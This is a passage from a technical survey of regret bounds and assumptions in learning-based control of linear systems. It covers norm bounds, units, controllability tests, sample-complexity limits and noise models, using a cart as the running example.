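Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári combine this set with optimism. At each update, the learner searches the models that are in both the confidence set and the admissible class (norm at most S, and the conditions on the gain and closed loop). It picks a model whose optimal average cost is within 1/√t of the lowest, and applies that model's optimal gain until the determinant of V has doubled. The search is a hard optimisation problem, and Abbasi-Yadkori's gradient method for it has no guarantee.

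If the true model is among the candidates, the chosen model's predicted cost is at most J* + 1/√t. The learner's actual cost can then be much higher than J* only where the chosen model mispredicts the next state, and these errors become rarer as the candidate set shrinks. Summing them gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If the true model is missing, the predicted cost can stay above J* by a constant amount, and the proof then does not rule out regret that grows linearly with T.

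Abbasi-Yadkori calls the assumption that S is known "restrictive" and leaves its removal to future work. The algorithm as written searches a class defined by the limits on the gain and the closed loop, although these limits are supposedly harmless because the user need not know them. Lale and colleagues list κ, γ and S as numbers the user must supply.

Optimism can lead the learner to choose poor inputs early on. Suppose it controls the cart using the admissible class of Lale and colleagues, the strongly stabilisable models with norm at most S. Before any data arrive, the lowest-cost model is A = 0, where the state vanishes after each step and the best gain is zero. Its predicted cost is 2σ² per step, against the cart's true 37.25σ². The learner therefore applies no input, so the cart coasts and the data contain no information about the motor. At the next update, the lowest-cost models come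 in pairs with B and −B, because reversing the motor does not change the optimal cost. The learner may then push the wrong way until the data rule out the wrong sign.

Lale and colleagues add random inputs in the early steps to prevent this. They ran their algorithm and the 2011 algorithm 200 times each, for 200 steps per run, on a slightly unstable system, with the best parameters they found for each. The largest state in a run averaged about 13 for their algorithm and about 9,600 for the 2011 algorithm.

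### Finding a number

For a machine with known mechanics, much of the bound comes from physics. If friction is negligible, the cart's A follows from the definition of velocity and the step length, and the second entry of B is 0.1 divided by the mass in kilograms. If a data sheet puts the mass between 0.5 and 2 kg, that entry lies between 0.05 and 0.2, and S = 1.44 is safe.

The entries of A dominate this figure, so S barely limits the motor's strength. With A correct, S = 1.5 still admits a motor 4.9 times as strong as the real one. Bounding the distance from a nominal model is better. Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort penalise the distance from an earlier estimate Θ₀ instead of from zero, so S in the radius becomes a bound on the error of Θ₀. If the cart's A is known and Θ₀ sets the motor entry to 0.125, that error is at most 0.075, one twentieth of 1.5. Earlier runs can also supply Θ₀ and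 its error bound, if the machine has not changed since.

Knowing A exactly may help even more. According to *Controller Identifiability* (2026), learners that know one of the two matrices can in some cases achieve expected regret of order (log T)² instead of √T. With A known, the exception is when B can change in a way that alters the optimal gain but leaves the closed loop under the original optimal gain K the same. This can't happen for the cart, because its optimal gain is not zero, so any change in B alters BK.

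A bound that is slightly too low can exclude every realistic model. If someone notes that the cart's two diagonal entries are 1 and rounds √2 down to S = 1.4, the class contains no cart with the right kinematics, because every such cart has a norm of at least 1.417, whatever its motor. The nearest model in the class is a cart whose position and velocity both shrink by about 1.5% per step without any control. With continued probing, the confidence set closes in on the true model until it no longer overlaps the class, and the algorithm has no model left to choose. This failure is a useful warning, but at the noise and probing levels above it could take several hours to appear.

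Setting the bound too high can make the exploration phase much longer. With λ fixed and the S term dominant, the time needed to reach a given accuracy grows with S², so a tenfold overestimate requires a hundred times as much exploration. A higher bound also makes Chen and Hazan's probes larger. In Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort's method, the matrix bound multiplies a slack term in the optimisation solved at each update, so its effect there is more than logarithmic.

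### The choice of units

Like κ, the bounds S and β depend on the choice of units. For the same one-kilogram cart, the table gives the smallest valid S, the norm of the gain (−1, −1.5), and the cost weight R that leaves the control problem unchanged.

| Units | ‖A‖ | ‖B‖ | Smallest S | ‖K‖ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metres, metres per second, newtons | 1.05 | 0.1 | 1.42 | 1.80 | 1 |
| Force in tens of newtons | 1.05 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.18 | 100 |
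| Force in tenths of a newton | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.42 | 18.0 | 0.01 |
| Position in millimetres | 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 1.50 | 1 |

Changing the force unit does not change the closed loop, but it moves the norms of B and K in opposite directions, so a unit that makes one assumption easy to meet can make another hard. A bound of S = 1.5 holds for the cart when force is in newtons but not when it is in tens of newtons. Leaving R at 1 after a change of force unit is a worse mistake, because it changes which gain is optimal. With position in millimetres and velocity in metres per second, the norm of A rises to 100, because 0.1 seconds at one metre per second is 100 millimetres. The weight on position in Q must then fall by a factor of a million to keep the cost the same.

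Some theorems also fix the scale of the costs, such as by requiring R to be at least 1. With force in tenths of a newton, the user must then multiply the whole cost by 100, which also multiplies the regret by 100. Choosing units to make a theorem's constants small is legitimate as long as every constant, including the noise level, is in the same units. Doing so can shorten the exploration phase.

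### Adjusting the bound during a run

Lale and colleagues suggest that a user who knows nothing about the system should start with conservative bounds and adjust them by watching how the system behaves, for example how the state grows. Their regret theorem assumes fixed values of κ, γ and S, so it does not cover the adjustment. Whether a guarantee still holds depends on whether the bounds are loosened or tightened, and on the evidence for the change.

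Lowering S because the state looks calm is unsafe, since a calm state is evidence only about A+BK. The two carts described earlier have different motors but the same closed loop under K = (−1, −1.5). Their system matrices have norms 1.42 and 1.54, so an S of 1.5 chosen after watching the state would be a valid bound for the first cart but too small for the second.

The user can still lower S safely. If the first S was valid, every model in the current confidence set has norm at most ‖Θ̂‖ + r/√v, where v is the smallest eigenvalue of V. The user can adopt that number as the new S. This adds no risk of failure if λ stays fixed, because the noise part of the confidence set holds at all steps at once, however the learner chooses its inputs from past data. In the example above, a user who began with S = 15 and λ = σ²/S² could reduce S to about 1.5 after 10,000 steps.

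Raising S after the state has grown is harder to justify. The true system lay outside the class until then, so the theorem doesn't bound the cost of that period. It is also unclear when to raise the bound. For the phase after exploration, Lale and colleagues prove a limit that the state should exceed only with small probability if the constants are right. With κ = 3.2 and γ = 0.073 for the cart's optimal gain, and the noise level used above, that limit is about 126 after 1,000 steps, whereas under a good gain the cart's state typically has length 0.05. A cart on a five-metre rail would run out of rail long before its state reached the limit.

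### Control without a known bound

For one simple system, a theorem covers adjusting by watching the state. *Controlling Unknown Linear Dynamics with Bounded Multiplicative Regret* (Carruth, Eggl and colleagues, 2021) studies a particle on a line whose position q follows dq = (aq + u)dt plus random noise. The coefficient a may be any real number, and no single gain stabilises the particle for every a. The cost is the integral of q² + u² up to a fixed time T.

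Their controller does nothing until |q| reaches 1, and then measures how long |q| takes to reach 2. If q grows like e^(at), doubling takes (ln 2)/a, so the doubling time gives an estimate of a. The controller sets a₁ to four times this estimate and applies u = −2a₁q. For a = 2 per second, doubling takes about 0.35 seconds, a₁ is about 8, and the position then decays at a rate of about 14 per second. If noise has made the estimate inaccurate and |q| reaches 4, the new a₁ is 4,096 times the old one, plus a fresh estimate from the latest doubling. The controller repeats this update at every further doubling.

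Carruth and colleagues prove that the expected cost is at most C times that of the best controller that knows a, where C depends only on T. This guarantee is weaker than sublinear regret, since a constant factor above the optimum can mean a large extra cost, but it bounds the expected cost, which the 2011 theorem does not. Abbasi-Yadkori points out that a bound holding with probability 1−δ does not bound the average cost here, because the state can grow exponentially in the remaining cases.

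Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2023) later looked for the controller with the lowest worst-case regret in *Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics in a Bounded Parameter Range*. They assume that a lies in a known interval but give it no probability distribution. They show that this controller is the one that would be best if a could take only finitely many values, with certain probabilities, and that its regret is highest at exactly those values. To find it, one guesses the values and probabilities, solves a partial differential equation for the best controller, and revises the guess until the regret is highest at the guessed values. The result assumes that this equation has a well-behaved solution, which their numerical work supports but they have not proved.

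*Controlling Unknown Linear Dynamics with Almost Optimal Regret*, a companion paper by Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2023), shows that the choice of interval matters little. It modifies any sufficiently well-behaved controller for a large enough bounded interval so that it works for every real a, with an arbitrarily small increase in worst-case regret. Regret here is the controller's expected cost divided by the optimal expected cost plus a negligible amount. The particle first drifts a short way from its start, and the time this takes indicates whether a is beyond the interval. Underestimating a large a is exponentially unlikely but exponentially costly, and near the origin the cost can outweigh the low probability. The controller therefore switches to a new estimate once |q| passes a threshold, where the noise is too weak to cause a second serious error.

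These results cover one state and one unknown number, with the effect of the input known. Carruth and colleagues list more states and more unknowns as an open problem, and worry that the computation would become impractical. An unknown motor direction already causes difficulty. For a particle that the input pushes forwards or backwards with equal probability, they conjecture that no best strategy exists, because a larger input at the right moment would always reveal the direction faster. *A Bounded Regret Strategy for Linear Dynamics with Unknown Control* (2023) studies the case where the input's effect is unknown.

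For systems with several states, methods that avoid a norm bound tend to need other knowledge. Faradonbeh and colleagues say that their analysis requires only stabilisability and a limit on how heavy the noise tails are. Simchowitz and Foster's learner needs no matrix bound but starts from a stabilising gain. Ibrahimi, Javanmard and Van Roy (2013), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for High Dimensional Linear Quadratic Systems*, use a confidence set that does not involve S and whose radius halves in every episode. To make each episode long enough, the user supplies an initial gain and several constants that describe how well that gain reveals the matrices.

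*Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (Fisher and Annaswamy, 2025) removes the need for an initial stabilising gain but keeps the bounds. It requires a known stable reference model that differs from the true system only in ways the input could cancel. For the cart, the reference can be the closed loop under K = (−1, −1.5), and the unknowns are the corresponding gain and the strength of the motor. The user must supply a bounded convex set for each, and every motor strength in the set must be invertible. An interval containing both positive and negative strengths also contains zero, which is not invertible, so the user has to know which way the motor pushes. The Frobenius bound S does not require this knowledge, but for a cart on a bench the motor's direction is probably easier to find than S.

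## Checking controllability, and whether a weaker condition is enough

Even if A and B are bounded, the input may be too weak to control the system. For example, a cart with a disconnected motor satisfies the bound S = 1.5, but no gain can stabilise it. Controllability rules out this case. Many regret theorems assume it, although some could use the weaker condition of stabilisability instead.

### The rank test

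Without noise, a system that starts at the origin reaches, after k steps, the state

x(k) = B u(k−1) + AB u(k−2) + … + A^(k−1)B u(0).

The reachable states are the linear combinations of the columns of C = [B, AB, …, A^(k−1)B]. The system is controllable if C has full row rank for some k. It is enough to check k equal to the number of states, because any later columns are combinations of the earlier ones.

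For the cart, B = (0, 0.1) and AB = (0.01, 0.1). These point in different directions, so the cart is controllable with k = 2. One step is too short because the force changes the velocity first and the position only a step later.

Two carts that receive the same force fail the controllability test, even if their masses differ. The force adds equal momentum to both, so the difference between their momenta never changes, and no input can bring both to rest if they start with different momenta.

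### The Hautus test and stabilisability

The rank test gives a yes or no for the whole system. The Hautus test also finds the part that the input cannot reach. For each eigenvalue λ of A, it asks whether the matrix [A−λI, B] has full row rank. If it does not, there is a vector q with qᵀA = λqᵀ and qᵀB = 0, and then

qᵀx(t+1) = λ qᵀx(t) + qᵀw(t)

whatever the input. For the two carts, qᵀx is the difference between the momenta and λ is 1.

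A system is controllable if every eigenvalue passes the Hautus test. It is stabilisable if every eigenvalue of absolute value 1 or more passes, because the modes of the other eigenvalues decay without control. Every controllable system is therefore stabilisable, but a stabilisable system may not be controllable.

Suppose an engineer adds the force of the wind to the cart's state. The motor has no effect on the wind, so the larger system is not controllable. If the engineer models the wind force as shrinking by 10% per step apart from new gusts, the wind's eigenvalue is 0.9 and the system is stabilisable. If the engineer models it as constant until the next gust changes it, the eigenvalue is 1 and the system is not even stabilisable. The cart is the same in both cases, and a good controller would probably behave similarly.

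Redundant states have a similar effect. If the engineer stores the previous position and velocity alongside the current ones, the current position minus the previous position minus a tenth of the previous velocity is always noise. No input can change this combination, so the four-state model is not controllable, but it is stabilisable because the combination's eigenvalue is 0. Lale and colleagues give non-minimal models of this kind as a practical case where controllability fails, and say that most real control systems are stabilisable. The wind example suggests that stabilisability depends on which states the engineer includes.

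### Putting a number on controllability

A system can pass the rank test by a tiny margin. Hazan and colleagues use a quantitative version of the test, which they credit to Cohen and colleagues. A system is (k, κc)-strongly controllable if C has full row rank and the norm of (CCᵀ)⁻¹ is at most κc.

The smallest sum of squared inputs that moves the system from the origin to a state d in k steps is dᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹d. So κc is the largest value of this sum over all states of unit norm. *Best of Both Worlds in Online Control* (2022) describes strong controllability similarly, as a measure of how long and how large an input must be to reach any state of unit norm.

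The force needed depends heavily on the number of steps. To move the cart one metre and stop it there in two steps, the motor must push with 100 newtons and then pull with 100 newtons, so the squared forces sum to 20,000. Over 50 steps, the motor can do this with a force that starts at 0.24 newtons and falls steadily to −0.24, and the sum is less than 1.

| Steps k | Duration | κc for the cart | κc under the gain (−1, −1.5) |
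|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 seconds | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| 10 | 1 second | 150 | 140 |
| 50 | 5 seconds | 8.5 | 29 |

The last column is there because Hazan and colleagues assume strong controllability of the pair (A+BK, B), where K is the gain the learner already has. Feedback never changes the result of the rank test, but it changes κc. Without feedback, κc keeps falling as k grows, since an early push has more time to move the cart. With feedback, the effects of old pushes fade, and κc levels off at about 29.

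Computing κc with the smallest possible k gives a needlessly weak guarantee. In the paper by Hazan and colleagues, κ stands for both the stability constant and κc, and the formula for the length of the exploration phase contains κ¹⁰. For the cart, increasing k from 2 to 50 reduces κ¹⁰ by a factor of more than 10²⁷, while k itself adds a factor of only 25.

A different margin is more useful when A and B are uncertain. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2021) uses the distance from uncontrollability, the norm of the smallest joint change to A and B that makes the system uncontrollable. By the Hautus test, this is the smallest singular value of [A−λI, B], minimized over all complex λ. For the cart it is about 0.087, a little less than the change of norm 0.1 that would disconnect the motor. So if the error in the engineer's model has norm below 0.087, the real cart is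 controllable too.

### From controllability to a benchmark

Proofs can use controllability to guarantee a good benchmark with computable constants. If inputs can bring any state to the origin in k steps, the total cost of doing so is finite, and the optimal controller's cost is no higher. This gives an upper bound on xᵀPx that depends only on k, κc and the matrix bound, where P is the Riccati solution. The constants κ and γ of the optimal gain then follow from the norm of P.

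For the cart at rest one metre from the origin, the 50-step plan has a total cost of about 23, counting position, velocity and force. This is a good upper bound on the optimal cost, which is 18.3. The two-step plan gives a bound of about 20,100.

Without such numbers, "bounded and controllable" is too weak an assumption. Consider the scalar system

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t) + w(t)

with cost x² + u². For a coefficient a in place of 1.2, the Riccati equation reduces to

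b²P² + (1 − a² − b²)P − 1 = 0.

| b | P for a = 1.2 | Optimal gain for a = 1.2 | κc for k = 1 | P for a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | −0.79 | 1 | 1.48 |
| 0.1 | 47 | −3.8 | 100 | 4.45 |
| 0.01 | 4,400 | −37 | 10,000 | 5.25 |

Every system in the table is controllable, and the matrices are never larger than 1.2 and 1. Yet for a = 1.2, P grows like 0.44/b² without limit as b shrinks, because controllable systems can be arbitrarily close to the system at b = 0, which is not stabilisable. A proof that needs one bound on P for all candidate models must therefore assume more than controllability and bounded matrices. A limit on κc would be enough, as would the limit on the optimal gain in Abbasi-Yadkori's admissible class. For example, a gain limit of 10 excludes the system with b = 0.01.

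With 0.9 in place of 1.2, κc grows just as fast, but P never exceeds 5.27. The state decays without control, so a weak input does little harm. A limit on κc would exclude these systems, but a limit on the stability constants would keep them, because the zero gain has κ = 1 and γ = 0.1 for every b.

Lale and colleagues use this second kind of limit. If the optimal gain is (κ, γ)-strongly stable and the cost matrices are at most the identity, they show that the norm of P is at most κ²(1+κ²)/γ. This bound doesn't require controllability, but for the cart, where κ = 3.2 and γ = 0.073, it is about 1,600, while the true norm is 29.5.

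### Recovering A when the noise is arbitrary

The other main use of controllability is in learning A. Hazan and colleagues warn that least squares can converge to the wrong matrices when the noise follows no probability law. They do not work out an example, but a scalar one is easy to construct.

Take x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t) + w(t), let u(t) be +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin, and let the noise be 1 at every step. The state then hovers around 2 with variance 4/3. The least-squares estimate of the coefficient 0.5 tends to

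0.5 + (average of w·x)/(average of x²) = 0.5 + 2/(16/3) = 0.875,

and more data do not help. With independent noise of mean zero the extra term would vanish, but here the noise and the state are both positive on average, so least squares credits some of the noise to the state. Adding a constant term to the regression repairs this example. It does not help if the noise alternates between +1 and −1, and in that case the estimate tends to 0.125.

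The method of Hazan and colleagues relies only on randomness the learner creates. Let M = A+BK, where K is the known stabilising gain.

1. The learner plays u(t) = Kx(t) + η(t), where each entry of η(t) is an independent coin toss, +1 or −1.
2. For each j from 0 to k, it averages x(t+j+1)η(t)ᵀ over the exploration phase. The state x(t+j+1) contains the term MʲBη(t), along with terms from the noise and the other coin tosses. Those terms are independent of η(t), so their products with it average to zero, while η(t)η(t)ᵀ averages to the identity. The result tends to MʲB.
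3. The learner then has estimates of B, MB, …, MᵏB. The matrix M turns each of these into the next, so M[B, MB, …, M^(k−1)B] = [MB, M²B, …, MᵏB]. The learner solves this equation for M by least squares.
4. It subtracts BK from M to get A.

Controllability matters in step 3. If the matrix on the left has full row rank, only one M satisfies the equation. Otherwise several do, and the data from the coin tosses don't determine which is correct.

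In the scalar example, where K is 0, the averages tend to 1 for j = 0 and 0.5 for j = 1. Their ratio is 0.5, the correct coefficient, for both the constant and the alternating noise.

The cart under K = (−1, −1.5) shows how a small margin magnifies errors. The three averages for k = 2 tend to (0, 0.1), (0.01, 0.085) and (0.0185, 0.07125). If the first row of M is (m₁, m₂), then 0.1 m₂ = 0.01 and 0.01 m₁ + 0.085 m₂ = 0.0185, so m₂ = 0.1 and m₁ = 1. An error of 0.001 in the value 0.0185 changes m₁ by 0.1. Solving for M can magnify errors by up to one over the smallest singular value of C. This factor is about 131 for k = 2 and 5.4 for k = 50. Even allowing for the errors in the additional averages, the error bound for k = 50 is about five times smaller.

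The method also requires the noise sequence, however irregular, to be fixed before the run. Suppose a slipping belt cancels a third of every push. If the engineer's model counts this as noise, the noise depends on η(t), so the averages in step 2 retain its effect and the motor's estimated strength is a third below nominal. For this fault, the weaker estimate happens to be the useful one. A disturbance that reacted to the coin tosses less regularly could make the estimates wrong for the rest of the run.

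### Chains with one input

Even a system with a comfortable margin can be very hard to learn if the input acts on most of the state only indirectly. The controllability index is the smallest k for which C has full row rank. It is 1 if an input acts directly on every state, 2 for the cart, and n for a chain of n states with an input only at the end.

Tsiamis and Pappas begin with a three-state system that is controllable but can be arbitrarily hard to identify. The third state drives the second with strength β, and the second drives the first with strength α. Noise enters the first and third states directly. To learn α, the learner needs the second state to move, and it moves only in proportion to β. As β shrinks, the number of samples needed grows without limit, although every such system passes the rank test.

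They then exclude these cases by requiring a distance from uncontrollability of at least 8/(n+1), which shrinks only slowly as the number of states n grows. For some of the remaining systems, any algorithm still needs a number of samples proportional to 4ⁿ to learn A. Their example is a chain in which each state keeps a fraction ρ < 0.5 of its own value and receives the same fraction of its neighbour's, with noise only at the two ends. A disturbance that enters at the far end is tiny by the time it reaches the second state, so the data contain almost no information about how the second state affects the first. By their bound, going from 5 states to 15 multiplies the required data by about a million. Exponentially large inputs could reduce the number of samples needed, but most machines could not withstand them.

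Control does not always require learning A, so this result leaves open whether finding a stabilising gain is equally hard. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) shows that it can be. The paper compares two chains of states that differ in one sign. In both, the first state never decays by itself, and the second state is the only other state that affects it, with strength +μ in one chain and −μ in the other. The first entry of a stabilising gain has opposite signs in the two chains, so the learner has to find out which sign applies. The input has to pass through the rest of the chain to reach the second state, and it is multiplied by μ < 1 at every link. Its effect on the first state is therefore small, and the noise, which enters only that state, hides it.

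If the learner is to fail with probability at most δ, and the mean squared input is σ_u², the number of samples N must satisfy

N σ_u² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1−μ)/μ)² log(1/(3δ)),

where κ, in this formula only, is the controllability index. For μ = 0.5, an index of 10, a 5% chance of failure and σ_u = 1, that is about 250,000 samples, or seven hours at the cart's sampling rate. With an index of 20 it is 2.6 × 10¹¹ samples, or about 830 years.

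This lower bound depends on noise not acting directly on most states. Tsiamis and Pappas show that a polynomial number of samples is enough to learn A when noise or inputs reach every state directly. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether stabilisation can still take exponentially many samples when noise reaches every state.

Regret can be exponential even with noise in every direction, in this case because the system is too easy to excite. Tsiamis and colleagues use a chain of integrators, in which each state adds up the values of the next. The cart is the shortest such chain when position is measured in tenths of a metre and force in tens of newtons. The example also includes a separate one-state system with its own input. Nothing in that system carries over from one step to the next, so the optimal controller never uses its input.

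Now suppose that this idle input might also push the chain slightly. Under the optimal controller the input is always zero, so the data say nothing about the push. To find out, the learner has to use the input, and the chain accumulates whatever reaches it, at a cost that grows exponentially with its length. For long enough horizons, the regret on some system close to this one is at least

√T · 2^((κ−1)/2) / (4√n),

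again with κ as the controllability index. The factor in front of √T is about 40 for an index of 20 and 21 states, and about 29,000 for an index of 40 and 41 states. The exponential cost that Chen and Hazan found for a learner with no stabilising gain is a one-off, but this one multiplies the leading term and so lasts for the whole run. The proof builds on Ziemann and Sandberg (2022), in *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems*, who show more generally that systems that are hard to control are also hard to learn to control.

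*The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) proves that learning the optimal controller can need exponentially many samples even when all the data is collected before control begins. In its example, a small error in the estimate of B makes the inputs slightly wrong, and the coupling between states amplifies the resulting errors.

These results describe the worst system in a class, so a particular long chain may be much easier. If every coupling along the chain is at least μ and no matrix norm exceeds M, Tsiamis and colleagues show that the samples needed for stabilisation and the regret are both at most exponential in the controllability index. If the index grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, both grow at most polynomially with the number of states. Adding actuators can therefore reduce the difficulty by lowering the index. Tsiamis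 and Pappas simulated a chain with an input at one end and found that the number of samples grew exponentially with its length. Growth was still exponential with a second input in the middle, which halves the index, but became polynomial with an input at every second state, which reduces the index to 2.

### Many inputs

More actuators also mean more columns of B to learn. Perdomo, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Dimension-Free Understanding of Adaptive Linear Control*, study whether regret must grow with the size of the system when there are very many states, even infinitely many. The number of states can matter less than it seems, because a learner can ignore directions that the noise hardly excites, but this reasoning doesn't apply to the number of inputs.

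Their lower bound holds even when controllability is as good as anyone could ask for. They take A close to half the identity, so that the system is stable without control, and B close to a matrix that passes the first few inputs straight to the states and ignores the others. Every system in the class is controllable in one step, with κc at most about 1.8. Yet for long horizons, with noise of variance 1 in each of d_x states and d_u inputs, where d_u is at least d_x, some system in the class causes any learner a regret of order

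√(d_x d_u² T).

The learner has to test many directions to find out whether the surplus inputs have small effects worth using. With ten times as many inputs, this regret bound is ten times larger, and it takes about a hundred times as many steps for the bound on the average extra cost to fall as low as before. Controllability measures how well the best combination of inputs can move the state, but the regret from learning depends on all the combinations that the learner cannot yet rule out.

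### Proofs that need only stabilisability

Most of the theorems for random noise do not really need controllability, because stabilisability already makes the optimal cost finite. If the noise also reaches every direction of the state, it excites the parts that the input cannot reach, so least squares can learn them. Faradonbeh and colleagues object to earlier work's controllability and norm conditions. The table combines their account, a comparison by Lale and colleagues, and the assumptions of the other theorems.

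| Analysis | Noise | Condition on the system | What the learner starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári | Random | Controllable | Bounds |
| Mania and colleagues | Random | Controllable | A stabilising gain |
| Simchowitz and Foster | Random | Stabilisable | A stabilising gain |
| Faradonbeh and colleagues | Random, possibly heavy-tailed | Stabilisable | A separate stabilising phase, if needed |
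| Perdomo and colleagues | Random | Stabilisable | Rough estimates of A and B |
| Lale and colleagues | Random | Stabilisable, with known κ and γ | Bounds |
| Hazan and colleagues | Arbitrary, bounded | Strongly controllable closed loop | A stabilising gain |
| Chen and Hazan | Arbitrary, bounded | Strongly controllable | Bounds |
| Xu | Arbitrary, bounded | None | A and B themselves |

For arbitrary noise, controllability is harder to do without. In the cart example with a wind force that shrinks by 10% per step, the wind may be still throughout the exploration phase and start to blow afterwards. The coin tosses never move the wind, so the learner's averages contain no information about how it fades or pushes the cart. The learner of Hazan and colleagues stops estimating A after exploration, so it would reconstruct the noise with the wrong model. A learner that kept updating its estimates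 could perhaps recover, but their theorem does not cover such a learner.

If a system fails the rank test and the noise may be arbitrary, the simplest remedy is to remove redundant states. Removing the stored readings loses nothing, because the current position and velocity determine the next state. The engineer can also drop the wind from the state and count it as part of w, but the noise bound W must then cover the strongest wind.

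### Low regret where no gain stabilises the state

Xu's method for known A and B separates choosing a policy from following it. The method applies to the load-balancing network that no gain can stabilise.

The learner simulates each benchmark policy on the noise that has actually occurred, which it can reconstruct because it knows A and B. At each step it picks one of the resulting trajectories, or an average of them, as a reference. It then applies the reference's input plus a correction that depends on the tracking error e, the gap between the real state and the reference state. The same noise acts on both, so it cancels from the gap:

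e(t+1) = A e(t) + B v(t) + δ(t+1).

Here v is the correction and δ is the jump that occurs when the learner changes its reference. All benchmark trajectories start from the same state and are subject to the same noise, so only their inputs can make them differ. The gap therefore always lies in the set of states that inputs can reach from the origin. The system is controllable on that set by construction, so some feedback can close the gap.

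For the two carts that share one force, the difference between their momenta plays the same role as the total load in the network. The learner only has to correct the carts' shared motion, which is as easy as controlling one cart.

The regret is at most the regret of the learner that chooses the references, plus the added cost of closing the gap after each change of reference. Let V(δ) be the total deviation in state and input needed to close a gap δ. If the cost has slope at most L, the added cost is at most L times the sum of V(δ) over all changes of reference. For N policies whose trajectories stay within a known distance of one another, this bound gives regret of order √(T log N). The policies may be nonlinear and need have nothing else in common.

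In the network, inputs move load along the links between nodes. The learner can close any gap in a single step, and V for the worst gap of length 1 is √(1 + 1/λ₂), where λ₂ measures how well connected the network is. This value is about 1.05 for ten nodes with a link between every pair. It is about 3.3 for ten nodes in a row, since load may have to pass through every node.

Xu also proves that, when inputs are unlimited and the benchmark policies do not react to past costs, no algorithm can beat this approach by more than a factor that depends only on the system. So for known matrices, the cost of moving between the benchmark trajectories determines the difficulty. Whether a gain can bring the whole state to the origin matters only if those trajectories differ in the parts of the state that the gain would have to stabilise.

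This result requires that the slope of the cost stay bounded and that the learner know the true A and B, which it needs to cancel the noise. A quadratic cost has a bounded slope only while the states stay in a bounded region. If gusts keep adding to the difference between the two carts' momenta, the carts drift apart and the slope grows with the distance. The regret could be low even if both carts have left the rail. If the learner uses estimates of A and B, part of the tracking error would come from the model and could lie in a direction that no input can correct.

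## Choosing a bound on the noise

The state bound κW/γ combines two constants of the closed loop, κ and γ, with the noise bound W. An engineer can compute κ and γ from a model, but W depends on gusts, friction and other effects the model leaves out, and past runs may not contain the worst of these. Some theorems therefore replace the bound on the noise with a weaker assumption, such as a limit on how often large noise values occur. The state bound then grows with the length of the run, and it grows faster under weaker assumptions.

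### Four assumptions about the size of the noise

The strongest assumption is a hard bound W on the norm of every noise vector. The state bound then doesn't depend on the horizon T.

Under sub-Gaussian noise with constant σ, a given coordinate exceeds y in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−y²/(2σ²)) at each step. Adding this up over n coordinates and T steps shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, no coordinate ever exceeds

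σ√(2 log(2nT/δ)).

This number times √n can replace W in the state bound. It grows only like √(log T).

Faradonbeh and colleagues assume sub-Weibull noise, which means that there are positive constants b₁, b₂ and α with

P(|wᵢ(t)| > y) ≤ b₁ exp(−y^α / b₂)

for every coordinate i and every y > 0. A smaller α allows heavier tails. Gaussian noise has α = 2, noise with exponential tails has α = 1, and the cube of a Gaussian variable has α = 2/3. The largest coordinate over T steps is then at most (b₂ log(b₁nT/δ))^(1/α), which grows like (log T)^(1/α). As α tends to infinity, this becomes a hard bound.

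The weakest assumption is that the noise has a finite moment E‖w‖^p for some p. Markov's inequality then replaces W with the bound (T·E‖w‖^p/δ)^(1/p), which grows like T^(1/p). Noise with power-law tails, such as Student's t noise, requires this assumption.

The table shows what replaces W at 99% confidence when the noise has two independent coordinates of variance 1.

| Noise | 10⁴ steps (17 minutes) | 10⁶ steps (28 hours) | 10⁸ steps (116 days) |
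|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Gaussian | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 14.5 | 19.1 | 23.7 |
| Fourth moment of each coordinate at most 9 | 67 | 211 | 669 |
| Only the variance known | 1,414 | 14,142 | 141,421 |

The last two rows hold for every distribution with those moments, so they overstate the largest value for most of these distributions. The choice of row still greatly affects the state bound. If the cart's noise has standard deviation 0.01 in each coordinate, the bound for 28 hours is about 2.2 metres with Gaussian noise and about five kilometres if the engineer knows only the variance.

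### Converting Gaussian noise into bounded noise

A theorem for arbitrary noise covers every sequence that stays within W. A user can therefore apply it to Gaussian noise by choosing a W that the noise exceeds with probability at most δ, and adding δ to the theorem's own failure probability.

For two coordinates of unit variance, a million steps and δ = 0.01, 2nT/δ is 4 × 10⁸, and its logarithm is 19.8. With probability at least 0.99, no coordinate exceeds √39.6 ≈ 6.3 in magnitude, so the length of the noise vector is at most √2 times that, which gives W ≈ 8.9 and W² ≈ 79. The mean squared length of the noise is only 2, so a regret bound proportional to W² is about 40 times larger than one proportional to the mean square.

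Half of this excess is avoidable, because the calculation allows both coordinates to reach their extremes in the same step, which almost never happens. For two independent Gaussian coordinates, the probability that the length exceeds r is exactly exp(−r²/2). Setting 10⁶·exp(−r²/2) equal to 0.01 gives W ≈ 6.07 and W² ≈ 37.

Even this W gives a loose bound on the state, because κW/γ allows for noise at full strength in the worst direction at every step. For the cart under the gain (−1, −1.5), the bound is about 220 for unit noise. But the cart's state is Gaussian, with variance at most 17.7 in any direction, and applying the exponential formula directly to the state gives a limit of about 26 over a million steps. For noise with standard deviation 0.01, the two limits are 2.2 and 0.26 metres of rail. An engineer who trusts the Gaussian model should use the smaller figure to judge whether the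 cart stays on the rail, and W only where a theorem requires it.

Some algorithms for Gaussian noise still need a noise bound W. The learner in *Rate-Optimal Online Convex Optimization in Adaptive Linear Control* estimates each noise vector from its prediction error and shortens any estimate longer than W to length W. It also draws simulated noise to compare its policies, so the user must supply the noise's true variance as well.

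### Why regret bounds for arbitrary noise contain W²

The learner of Hazan and colleagues uses gradient descent to adjust the weights it gives to recent noise vectors. The noise bound enters the proof three times:

1. It limits the state and the input to a radius D, which is proportional to W.
2. Within that radius, the slope of the cost is at most GD, so the slope is proportional to W too.
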